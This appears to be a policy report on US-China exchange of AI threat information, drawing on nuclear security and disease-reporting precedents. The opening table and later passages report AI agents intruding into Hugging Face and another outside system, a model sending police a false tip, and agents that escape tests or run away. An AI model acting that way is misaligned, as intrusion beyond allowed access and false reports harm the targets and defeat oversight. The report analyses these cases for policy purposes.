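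| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | More than two months later | 7 October |

A government can't promptly report an incident that its own companies take months to find. The White House has started to address part of this problem with a reporting mandate, which Anthropic's October disclosures prompted, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). But companies can only report incidents they know about. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, which is another reason to let the victim's country use the incident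 channel.

These cases also suggest how much a sender would have to reveal. In its October disclosure, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A government could similarly send its rival a sanitised report, without sources, methods or dangerous technical detail. But it would be harder to hide what the incident implies about the model's abilities. Anyone who learns that an unreleased OpenAI model drove the Hugging Face intrusion also learns roughly what that model can do.

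### Help with biological weapons

Chan thinks AI tools can help unskilled groups develop biological or chemical weapons at an expert level, but experiments with novices make this less certain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference could easily be due to chance.

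The novices with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the result is weak evidence of safety today.

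AI appears to help more with planning. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution, and said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A novice with a good plan would still have to do the laboratory work, and it is uncertain how much current models would help with that. The trials also provide little evidence about specialised tools for designing viruses and proteins, which Chan considers especially risky and which may help trained biologists more than beginners.

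The practical value of a warning depends on what the recipient can do about the threat. Qi argues that AI design tools become most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight and access to materials across borders. A supplier who is warned that a particular customer is trying to buy suspicious genetic material can refuse the order, but a warning that a new model is good at biology gives the recipient nothing to stop. Sharing examples of the model's output could also be dangerous in itself.

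Both countries worry about this threat. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the talks with Tsinghua, said in the Brookings interview from Geneva that he had heard concern about AI and biology from Chinese participants and others. He was unsure whether Trump and Xi could discuss anything so sensitive.

### Where to start

Most of the Brookings and Tsinghua authors would start with misuse by non-state actors. Xiao calls it the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, with cyberattacks and biological misuse as the first subjects. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan, adds that keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals does not require either country to limit its own AI development, so neither has to worry about giving up an advantage. Michael O'Hanlon, who also replied to Chan, supports sharing information about dangerous actors but doubts it will be enough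 while the major powers are using advanced technology against one another.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes starting with loss of human control over advanced AI. Published shortly before the September talks, it recommends that the Americans open them with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident, then take questions from the Chinese. The think tank considered it too weak a response to the year's incidents to ask labs to police themselves and share information about cyberattacks. It also thought Beijing had selfish reasons to listen, because an uncontrolled AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It argued that Chinese leaders probably fear a model rushed out by an American lab more than anything their own labs might build.

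The two camps disagree more about what the talks should achieve than about warnings. Xiao also wants the governments to communicate about unexpected behaviour by advanced models. The Center for American Progress wants such conversations to lead to "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI. That goes much further than exchanging threat information, and on 8 September Bessent dismissed a pause, saying China would not pause. The subject is also harder to define. The Center notes that Chinese experts use "loss of control" in many senses. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV used an account it runs to demand that the talks first separate genuine security threats from technological competition.

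Starting with loss of control would also make the exchange lopsided. All the agent incidents described here involved American models, so the United States would at first do most of the reporting. Chinese labs may have had fewer such incidents or published fewer of them. Crime and fraud, by contrast, have victims in both countries, so both have something to report.

The case for including agents from the beginning is still strong. A runaway agent is the threat most likely to look like an attack by the other government, and American companies have already published much of what a briefing would contain. The most workable start is therefore to share routine warnings about criminal attacks and fraud, and to open the incident channel for runaway agents from the first day. Neither step requires the two governments to agree on slowing AI development.

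## What nuclear security cooperation shows

The United States and China have exchanged sensitive safety knowledge before, mostly about nuclear material. The theft of uranium or plutonium has much in common with the AI threats that are suited to information sharing. Terrorists could use the stolen material against either country, neither government is likely to be behind the theft, and good advice helps guards prevent it. The table compares three joint projects.

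| Project | What the countries shared | Who ran it | What each gained | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory exchange, 1994 to 1999 | Methods for guarding and counting nuclear material, and for controlling exports | Nuclear weapons laboratories, under government supervision | China learned modern methods; the US saw inside China's weapons complex | American accusations of espionage |
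| Center of Excellence in Beijing, opened in 2016 | Training and equipment for nuclear security staff | The US Energy Department and China's Atomic Energy Authority | China got a training centre; the US got better protection of material in Asia | It left out military sites, and official contact has since lapsed |
| Reactor conversions in Ghana and Nigeria, 2009 to 2018 | Design and testing of a safer fuel | A research institute from each country, with the host countries | Both removed bomb-usable uranium from places where terrorists might steal it | Three other countries had not converted their reactors by June 2020 |

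### The laboratory exchange

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts with China on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, worked mainly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) describes an arrangement unofficial in form but closely supervised. The United States sent China no money. Government officials stayed out of the scientists' sessions, but a group from six US government bodies checked that the work fitted American policy.

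The main project was a model storeroom near Beijing with real nuclear material in it. The Chinese scientists supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer that controlled entry and alarms, and accounting software. For a week in June 1998, the two groups showed Chinese officials and industry managers how the parts worked as one system, according to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). The scientists also drafted a joint glossary, whereas the September 2026 texts on AI define none of their terms.

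Some proposals came too close to military secrets. In 1996 the Americans suggested the two countries jointly analyse the tremors from their mines, so that nobody would mistake a mining blast for a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data would help reveal how powerful those tests had been.

That fear was reasonable. Yanliang Pan writes in The Foreign Service Journal that American scientists and intelligence staff had already visited China's test site at Lop Nur, and that what they learned about its tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons. Hecker adds that three of the five Americans who went there in 1990 had ties to intelligence analysis, and that their hosts knew it. An AI exchange would give both countries similar opportunities to gather intelligence, because an engineer who explains how a lab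 contains its AI agents also reveals something about the agents.

A country can also use the help it receives as leverage against the country that gave it. In August 1997, 18 Chinese weapons scientists attended a workshop in Beijing on how American scientists help their government control nuclear exports. American experts later advised China on its export rules. Pan notes that China now uses its export controls to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

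### How the exchange ended

In 1998 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October it widened the inquiry to espionage at the American nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, a chapter of the committee's report, lists "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists among China's methods of collecting intelligence.

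The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos on 6 March 1999. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker thinks the charge understated Lee's serious security violations.

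A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified information about American warhead programmes by espionage, and had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. But the panel saw potential value in scientific contacts with China and urged a separate assessment of them.

The evidence that the exchange itself leaked secrets is much weaker. The informant came forward in 1995 and the joint workshops began in 1996, so the workshops cannot explain the leak that started the investigation. Earlier contacts are harder to rule out as a source, because Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the exchange, argues that elaborate controls were in place from the start. Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations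 about Los Alamos. He is not a neutral witness, since he directed the laboratory until 1997 and helped found the exchange.

The exchange stopped anyway. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. When the US tried to restart the work in late 2003, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's warhead programme, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), persuaded his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial".

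Qian's demand was partly personal. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox report, and even the families of the scientists who built China's weapons wondered whether the scientists had stolen their achievements. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration put the two conditions in writing, and the weapons laboratories never resumed the exchange. If the two governments had published a yearly statement of what each had gained, Brooks could at least have quoted it. An AI exchange could start such a record in its first year.

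### What survived

Civilian work recovered much sooner. In 2005 American laboratories gave another demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In January 2011 Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to build a nuclear security training centre together.

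The Center of Excellence opened in Beijing on 18 March 2016. Both countries financed it, and it can train about 2,000 people a year from China and the rest of the Asia-Pacific, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016). Simon Thorpe of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, writes that its courses cover intrusion detection, armed response and the interception of smugglers.

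The centre did not restore the military cooperation that the Cox affair had ended. In 2016, the Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* observed that the two countries were cooperating in every area except the military sector, arguably the most important one. Hecker believes China's weapons sites learned from its civilian institutes, but he is not sure how much they adopted.

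Official contact then declined again. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China, citing technology theft and possible military use. Thorpe describes official channels as "down" and thinks a similar centre would be exceedingly difficult to build today. A Chinese agency still runs the existing centre, which is now used more for training than for communication between the governments. American and Chinese experts met there in July 2026 for unofficial talks on subjects including AI-driven cyberattacks on nuclear facilities.

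The reactor conversions were a more complete success. China had sold miniature research reactors to Ghana, Nigeria, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. They ran on highly enriched uranium, which terrorists could use in a simple bomb. In 2009 the United States and China agreed to convert them to low-enriched uranium, which nobody can use directly in a weapon. According to Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress's *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, the United States paid $1.7 million and built a test facility in China, while China paid to convert the reactors it had supplied.

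The engineers had to preserve each reactor's performance without changing its basic dimensions. In Nigeria, they cut the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, from 90% to 13% and compensated by putting almost ten times as much uranium into the core. Argonne National Laboratory and the China Institute of Atomic Energy finished converting the Ghanaian reactor in July 2017 and the Nigerian one in November 2018.

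The amounts of uranium were small. The NNSA (2017) announced that about one kilogram of highly enriched uranium went back to China from Ghana, while the usual estimate for a bomb is about 25 kilograms. The timing is more impressive, because the Nigerian reactor started up on its new fuel in the same year that the United States restricted nuclear exports to China. The project had a definite end, revealed little about either country's weapons and dealt with a danger in a third country that wanted help.

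In June 2020, Iran, Pakistan and Syria still had reactors that had not been converted to low-enriched uranium (LEU). Pakistani researchers had watched the conversion in Ghana, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Research reactor in Ghana converted to LEU* (2017). Engineers had already converted two reactors of the same type, so politics was probably a bigger obstacle than the technology.

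Some of the cooperation most relevant to AI took place in private conversations about North Korea. Hecker, who had moved to Stanford University, visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010 and discussed each trip afterwards with Chinese weapons scientists in Beijing. They had not seen the North Korean sites, but they could compare his descriptions with the early years of China's own programme. The two sides were sharing information about a threat from a third party. Hecker thinks the talks improved both governments' assessments, though he admits that his own assessments had little influence on American policy.

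Agreeing that a threat existed also took time. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and he needed several visits and workshops to persuade them otherwise. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford continued this kind of technical work with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020.

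### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code, so a thief cannot use the weapon and an officer cannot fire it on his own authority. In 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. His administration made the basic idea public, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it.

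Washington had a selfish reason to help, since a Soviet weapon fired without orders could have destroyed an American city. Helping also carried little military risk, because the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal and its engineers could not build a better warhead just from hearing that a weapon could have a coded lock.

China had less success. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur as a private citizen and brought home a Chinese request for help with the locks. By his account, Energy Department officials refused because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, a decision he thought short-sighted.

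The legal reason looks weak. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but it counts China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, as a nuclear-weapon state. American secrecy law was probably a more serious obstacle, because it is hard to explain how to fit a lock inside a warhead without discussing the warhead itself.

Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in safety again in 1994. Hecker recommended including safety in the laboratory exchange, but the State Department limited the work to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Much of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia might already have helped China with the locks, in which case the American refusal denied China very little.

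The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a broader explanation of such cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that whether rivals can transfer a safety technology depends on how complex it is, as well as on whether their leaders want to. A speech or conversation can convey a simple idea, but a complex technology also involves know-how that experts can pass on only by working together. To do that, they need enough trust not to fear that the other side is after their secrets. On this view, governments that wait for a crisis before letting their experts meet may act too late.

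The reactor conversions fit Ding's argument well. Redesigning a core took years of joint work, and the Chinese institute involved had been dealing with American laboratories since the 1980s. The locks fit only partly. The Soviet Union could use a simple idea, as Ding would expect, whereas China wanted practical help. Trust between experts may be necessary for complex transfers, but it did not overcome political fear. By 1994 American and Chinese weapons scientists had known one another for years, and Washington still kept weapon safety out of their exchange.

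Cause and effect are also hard to separate with only a handful of cases. Governments usually let their weapons scientists meet because they already want to cooperate, so good relations between experts may partly reflect political will.

Ding's distinction favours starting AI cooperation with threat information. A warning that a criminal group is attacking hospitals is simple, and the recipient can use it without learning how the sender builds its models. Teaching a rival's engineers to contain runaway agents would be much more complex. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the history of the locks. It suggests that incident reporting or risk management procedures may be safer subjects than technical cooperation, which could help China advance its AI.

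RAND's worry applies to safety methods in particular. Locks on nuclear weapons can make a general more willing to disperse them and keep them ready. Similarly, a company that learns to control its AI agents better may release more powerful ones sooner.

### Accident notices and smuggling reports

After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* that September, and it took effect in October. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) lists 133 parties, including four international organisations. The United States and China are both parties.

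The convention requires a country to send a notice if an accident at one of its nuclear facilities releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border. The release must also be large enough that it could matter for another country's safety. The convention sets no numerical threshold, so the country that had the accident first judges whether the release is large enough. Countries don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may do so voluntarily.

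The country must immediately tell the states that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what happened, when and where. The IAEA passes this information on. The country must then promptly supply further details, including the facility involved, the assumed or established cause and how the accident may develop. It also reports on the radioactive release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective steps.

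A government has to share only the information "then available" to it, so it can't justify staying silent until its investigation is finished. A similar rule would have helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but didn't know whose they were. It could have sent a useful notice without stating the cause.

The IAEA set up its Incident and Trafficking Database in 1995 for routine information exchange, to help countries combat nuclear smuggling and find patterns in it, according to the agency's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*. Reporting is voluntary. Participating states and selected international organisations can use the detailed reports, while the public sees mainly totals and trends. This confidentiality matters because a government that reports a theft admits that its security failed.

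The database covers 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, reported by 145 participating states. The IAEA considers only 359 of the incidents, or nearly 8%, likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Many of the others involve material that somebody lost or threw away improperly.

Combining countries' reports reveals patterns that one country might miss. Almost 55% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts happened during transport, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). A government with only three thefts on record could not tell whether lorries or storerooms needed more guards. An AI company that has seen only three runaway agents likewise has too few cases to find a pattern.

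A lack of reports is harder to interpret. Only 34 of the 145 states reported any incidents in 2025, according to the trade news service NucNet. The other 111 may have had no incidents, missed them or chosen not to report them. The number of reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older cases. Counts in an AI database would also depend on who reports and when, so a rise in its early years could mean only that more companies had started to report.

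### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record supports starting with narrow projects that do not involve either country's own weapons, and keeping experts and officials in separate channels. Before Hecker's visit in October 1994, the physicist Yang Fujia, who had arranged many of the early contacts, advised him to come either as a scientist and deal with the laboratory, or as an official and deal with the ministry, with "no mixing." Separate channels in an AI exchange could likewise let engineers discuss how AI agents escape from tests without every remark being treated as a government statement.

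Uranium is physical and countable in a way that AI models are not. When the kilogram from Ghana reached China, inspectors could weigh it and confirm that Ghana no longer had it. Someone who steals an AI model makes a copy and leaves the original in place. Two governments could warn each other about the theft, but they could not resolve it by returning the model, because recovering one copy does not show that no others exist.

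Other countries can also check for a nuclear accident by measuring radiation. Sweden found out about Chernobyl this way, without Soviet help, and a government that knows its neighbours have monitors has a reason to report an accident before they do. An AI incident may leave evidence only in a company's own logs. Outsiders who are attacked by an agent can detect the incident, as Hugging Face did, but a dangerous failure inside a lab could stay secret for as long as the lab wanted.

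Another difference is that governments controlled the nuclear weapons laboratories and could order them to cooperate or stop, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models and the records of their misuse. One advantage of private ownership is that companies and universities can keep talking when officials stop, as Stanford did, but only as long as their governments allow it.

Nuclear projects could also proceed slowly. The conversion in Nigeria came nine years after the agreement on research reactors, and the problem was still much the same. AI companies release several generations of models in that time, so only the slower parts of an AI exchange, such as common definitions and testing methods, could take that long.

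The two countries were also far less equal in nuclear weapons in the 1990s than they are in AI today. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so the Americans could teach basic security without much fear of losing their lead. In AI, each country has more to offer the other but also more reason to worry about what it reveals.

The division between civilian and military work may be the hardest part of nuclear cooperation to reproduce for AI. Nuclear cooperation survived after 1999 because the two governments could exclude the weapons laboratories and continue with civilian institutes. AI cannot be divided this way because the same model can help a hospital and an army, as the National Security Agency's reported plans for Anthropic's Mythos illustrate. Governments would therefore have to base sharing decisions on the type of information, because excluding every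 organisation with military ties could leave out the companies that know most about the incidents.

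## What cooperation on disease and biological weapons shows

The nuclear projects could take years, but a warning about a new disease loses most of its value within weeks, so outbreaks are closer to AI incidents in urgency. The United States and China have had formal agreements on influenza surveillance since 1989, and China's speed in sharing information has varied across three outbreaks that have begun there since. China was slow to report SARS in 2003 but quick to report the influenza virus H7N9 in 2013. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus 11 days after the first public notice, but the government also restricted its laboratories and has never satisfied the World Health Organization's (WHO) requests for data on the virus's origin.

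### SARS and the rules that followed

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in the southern province of Guangdong in late 2002. Local officials tried to keep the news from the national government, as Seligsohn explains in *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*. The WHO heard of the disease from an unofficial source on 10 February 2003. It asked the Chinese government, which said only that the outbreak was "under control". A WHO team that included an American influenza specialist reached China on 23 February but had to wait for access to the affected area. Meanwhile, cases appeared in Hong Kong, South-East Asia and Toronto.

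The concealment extended to the national government. In April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that hospitals in Beijing had far more patients than the health ministry admitted. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339.

SARS caused about 8,000 cases and 800 deaths worldwide. Vong, O'Leary and Feng conclude in *Early response to the emergence of influenza A(H7N9) virus in humans* (2014) that China's late detection of SARS and poor communication probably led to many avoidable cases and damaged its economy and reputation. The criticism is more credible because Feng worked for China's disease control agency.

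China's silence broke few international rules. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005 governments extended them to any event that might become an international health emergency. Since the new version took effect in 2007, a country has had to follow these steps:

1. It assesses any report of an urgent event within 48 hours.
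2. Its officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade.
3. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country notifies the WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment.
4. It then keeps sending what it has, such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths.

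Governments must notify the WHO of a few diseases, including SARS and any new type of human influenza, regardless of the answers. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports like the tip of February 2003. It can ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to send at least a first reply.

An official can answer the four questions without knowing what caused the event. A reporting threshold for AI incidents needs the same quality.

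### Trained people and a fast warning

American involvement in Chinese disease control began before SARS. In October 2001 China started a programme to train field epidemiologists, the investigators who trace an outbreak to its source. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent a senior epidemiologist to help at the request of its counterpart, China CDC, according to the US agency's *The China Field Epidemiology Training Program*. The US CDC opened an office in Beijing in 2003. A joint programme on new infectious diseases followed in 2006, with its office inside China CDC.

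The influenza laboratories worked together most closely. *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song et al., 2019) describes how China's network grew from 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals in 2000 to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals in 2014. American support helped train more than 2,500 Chinese health workers. China paid for most of the expansion, including the equivalent of $46 million in 2009, while the Americans concentrated on training, quality checks and new techniques. Scientists from both agencies wrote the paper about their own project, so its praise for the partnership should be discounted somewhat, but the network's growth is easy to measure.

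Warnings went in both directions. In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in North America, and the American CDC published its first full genome by 25 April, according to *Data, disease and diplomacy*. The CDC also shared the sequence with the Chinese influenza centre, which used it to develop test kits for its own laboratories and later gave kits to other countries. Directors and experts from the two agencies held regular conference calls early in the pandemic.

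Four years later, on 26 February 2013, doctors in Shanghai raised the alarm about three cases of severe pneumonia in one family. Chinese scientists identified the cause as H7N9, an influenza virus never before seen in people. On 31 March the government notified the WHO and published the genetic sequences of the viruses from the first three patients. It sent live virus to foreign laboratories on 10 April. Vong and colleagues note that identifying the SARS virus had taken about five months.

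The follow-up was thorough too. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* counts 166 updates on H7N9 between April 2013 and January 2017, posted on a password-protected WHO site open to every member government's contact point. Two American epidemiologists travelled to China to help analyse the cases and plan studies, and two senior Chinese scientists spent three months at the American CDC learning a new sequencing method.

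It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the partnership. The rules had changed since SARS, China had spent heavily on its laboratories, and its leaders remembered how much their silence had hurt them. H7N9 also rarely passed from person to person, so admitting to it was less alarming than admitting to SARS. The trained staff and tested laboratories still seem a necessary part of the explanation, because a government must be able to recognise a new virus before it can report it.

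How quickly China reported H7N9 also depends on when the count starts. WHO's *Health investment pays off in China* (2018) praises China for reporting the outbreak within 24 hours of confirming it. But by then 33 days had passed since the alarm in Shanghai, most of them spent identifying the virus. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have met a similar rule that counted from confirmation, despite having missed warning signs for weeks.

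### Withheld samples and empty desks

In August 2018 American officials complained that China had stopped sending samples of the H7N9 flu virus. Baumgaertner (2018) reported in *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus* that US health authorities had waited more than a year for samples needed for vaccines and treatments. WHO rules required countries to share them "in a timely manner". Larry Kerr, a US health official quoted in the University of Toledo's *China has not provided samples of the dangerous virus, H7N9* (2018), said the process normally took several months.

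The WHO, however, told a Chinese state newspaper that the American CDC had received five H7N9 viruses from China since May 2018, and that China CDC was still uploading genetic sequences (Shan and Wang, *China sharing virus samples, WHO says*, 2018). It added that the rules for moving dangerous viruses across borders had become more complex.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, since the five viruses that arrived from May onwards could have followed a long gap. Neither account establishes whether the gap was deliberate. Some American scientists suspected a link with the trade dispute, which was escalating that summer. But China had also gone almost a year without sending H5N1 samples from human cases before it resumed in May 2007, according to CIDRAP News' *China resumes sending human H5N1 samples* (2007). There was no trade war then, but China did have a grievance.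 In November 2006 the WHO had apologised to China for the misuse of samples it had shared earlier, according to CIDRAP News' *Chinese promise H5N1 samples, deny claim of new strain* (2006).

China kept publishing sequences while the samples were in dispute. Anyone can email a sequence, but shipping a live virus requires permits, a licensed carrier and a recipient the sender trusts with it. Similarly, in an AI exchange, describing an incident will probably be easier than handing over the logs or the model itself.

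The partnership was also losing staff. A 2005 memorandum on infectious disease, which had supported much of the joint work, lapsed in 2017. The American CDC's staff in China then fell from about 47 to about 14, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) checked the agency's figures and found that none of the Americans who had worked on threats like the coronavirus remained. Linda Quick, an epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency and advised the field training programme, was one of the last to leave. She left in July 2019 after learning that Washington would end her post that September, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China's Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*.

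The CDC said the decision reflected the maturity of the Chinese programme and had nothing to do with how late it learned of the new disease. The first claim is plausible, since China needed less teaching by then, but an adviser who no longer needs to teach can still be useful by hearing of outbreaks early. Nobody can know whether Quick would have heard about the one in Wuhan. Her Chinese colleagues in Beijing may have learned of it only at the end of December, in which case she could have given Washington a few days' extra warning at most.

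### COVID-19 by date

The table separates what the record establishes about the first weeks of the pandemic from what remains in dispute.

| Date | Established | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2019 | A Beijing laboratory submits a nearly complete genome to GenBank, an American public database, which does not publish it because technical details are missing | Which Chinese officials knew of it |
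| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases of pneumonia, and the WHO's China office finds the notice online | Whether this counts as China notifying the WHO |
| 3 January 2020 | China gives the WHO details of 44 patients. Its National Health Commission bars laboratories from publishing without permission and tells them to hand over or destroy samples | Whether the order was meant to protect the public or to control the news |
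| 11 January | A Shanghai team's genome appears online, and the government shares the genome with the WHO | Why the government had not released one earlier |
| 12 January | The authorities close the Shanghai team's laboratory for "rectification" | Whether they were punishing it for publishing |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people | How early they had good evidence of this |

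The WHO's early timeline gave the impression that Wuhan had reported the cases to it, but according to a fuller version in mid-2020, WHO staff had found the announcement on a website. China answered when the WHO asked for verification on 1 January. So the part of the rules written with SARS in mind, which lets the WHO follow up unofficial news, worked better than the part that relies on governments to report cases themselves.

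Publishing the genome was the most valuable act of sharing in the pandemic. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, without needing a sample of the virus. But the Associated Press found that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus more than a week before anyone published the genome. Chinese officials later confirmed the order to destroy samples and defended it as a safety measure for laboratories that lacked permission to handle a dangerous virus. That rule is reasonable in itself, but it does not explain the ban on publishing.

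Contacts between the two disease agencies helped less than they had in 2013. Their directors spoke by telephone in early January 2020. The American CDC then offered to send a team of experts, but more than a month later it was still waiting for an invitation, according to The New York Times' *C.D.C. and W.H.O. Offers to Help China* (2020). American experts were finally admitted in February as members of a WHO mission. Seligsohn argues that the WHO had often made such access possible, because Chinese officials found it easier to admit Americans as part of an international team. Her history also quotes a participant who called one such visit, to southern China in 1998 after an outbreak of bird flu, a "complete whitewash", with the live bird markets shut for the occasion.

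The origin of the virus is still unknown. An international team spent four weeks in China in early 2021 and, with its Chinese partners, judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, then said the team had struggled to get raw data. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, replied that foreign and Chinese experts had seen the same data, according to the National Health Commission's *Data sharing thorough in WHO report, expert says* (2021). These statements could both be true, since both groups may have seen the same incomplete data.

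*China Defends Its COVID-19 Data-Sharing As WHO Repeats Its Call* (ASCP, 2025) reports that in December 2024 the WHO again asked China for data and access, calling this "a moral and scientific imperative". China answered that it had shared more than any other country. In June 2025 a WHO expert group said it still lacked hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and information about work at the city's laboratories. These gaps are well documented, but they do not show which explanation of the virus's origin the missing records would support.

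### Why a clear deadline was not enough

The International Health Regulations, which nearly every government has accepted, set a precise deadline for reporting outbreaks, but it runs from when the country with the outbreak decides its assessment is complete. The national government also relies on hospitals and city officials to pass on the news. After SARS, China built a system that let hospitals report unusual pneumonia directly to Beijing. According to later press investigations, local health officials in Wuhan kept cases out of that system in December 2019 while they decided what to say.

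The rules also have no penalty for failing to report. The WHO cannot enter a country without permission or fine a government that reports late. Under the separate rules on sharing influenza viruses, a country that refuses to share faces no direct legal consequences either, according to *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*.

Governments have strong reasons to withhold information about disease outbreaks. *Data, disease and diplomacy* lists economic harm, the fear of blame for causing a pandemic, and worries about who will profit from the data. South Africa's experience shows that the fear of economic harm is realistic. In November 2021 its scientists told the world about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus within days of detecting it, which helped other countries prepare. The United States and many European countries soon restricted travel from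 southern Africa, which gives other governments a reason to hesitate before reporting a worrying laboratory result.

A deadline is still somewhat useful. It gives legal backing to an official who wants to report, and it lets outsiders establish afterwards how late a notice was. It works best when there is little to lose by reporting, as with H7N9, but it is also least needed in those cases.

### Declarations that nobody checks

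Biological weapons are a harder case, because the reporting government may itself be the suspect. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual declarations as a confidence-building measure. By 15 April each country should describe its highest-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

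Only a little over 100 of the nearly 190 members have filed declarations in recent years, among them the United States and China. The United States publishes its declarations, while China's have generally been available only to other governments.

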